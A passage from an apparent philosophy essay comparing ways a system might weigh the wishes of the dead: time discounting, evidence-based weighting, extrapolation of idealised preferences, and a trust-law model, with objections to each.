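| Old wishes less than recent ones | The view that a loss is no smaller for coming later |
| Only wishes that left some evidence | Equal treatment of people who left no records |
| What the dead would want if they knew what we know | Some of what they actually wanted |
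| The wishes of future people too | Much of the living's own influence |
| Wishes of the dead only about their property and promises made to them | The wishes of people who owned little |

Fading is the easiest to calculate. If a wish lost half its weight every 25 years, the wishes of someone who died a century ago would have a sixteenth of the weight of a living person's, and those of someone who died a thousand years ago about a trillionth. But there is no obvious reason to choose 25 years, and, as in Byrne's case, it is doubtful that age alone makes a wish matter less.

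Relying on evidence is easier to justify. If a system has no idea whether a dead woman would have welcomed a change, her wishes give it no reason to choose either way. This reduces the influence of the dead without denying that they have interests, but it favours kings and authors over the illiterate. The medieval Christians would also still have influence, because we know roughly what they wanted.

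Yudkowsky's kind of extrapolation might remove such preferences. Someone from 1300 who had learned everything we know might no longer mind what religion her descendants followed. But she might still mind very much, and a system that kept extrapolating until she agreed with us would only be counting living people's preferences a second time.

The approach in the last row of the table follows trust law. Nora's wishes would govern the money she set aside for the wetland, for a limited time and under supervision, but would have no weight in other decisions. This approach avoids the majority because it doesn't add up preferences, so it gives up the idea that a system should satisfy as many preferences as it can. It also does nothing for the mother of 1348 if she owned nothing and everyone who made her a promise is dead, although she may have wanted something as much as Nora wanted the wetland.
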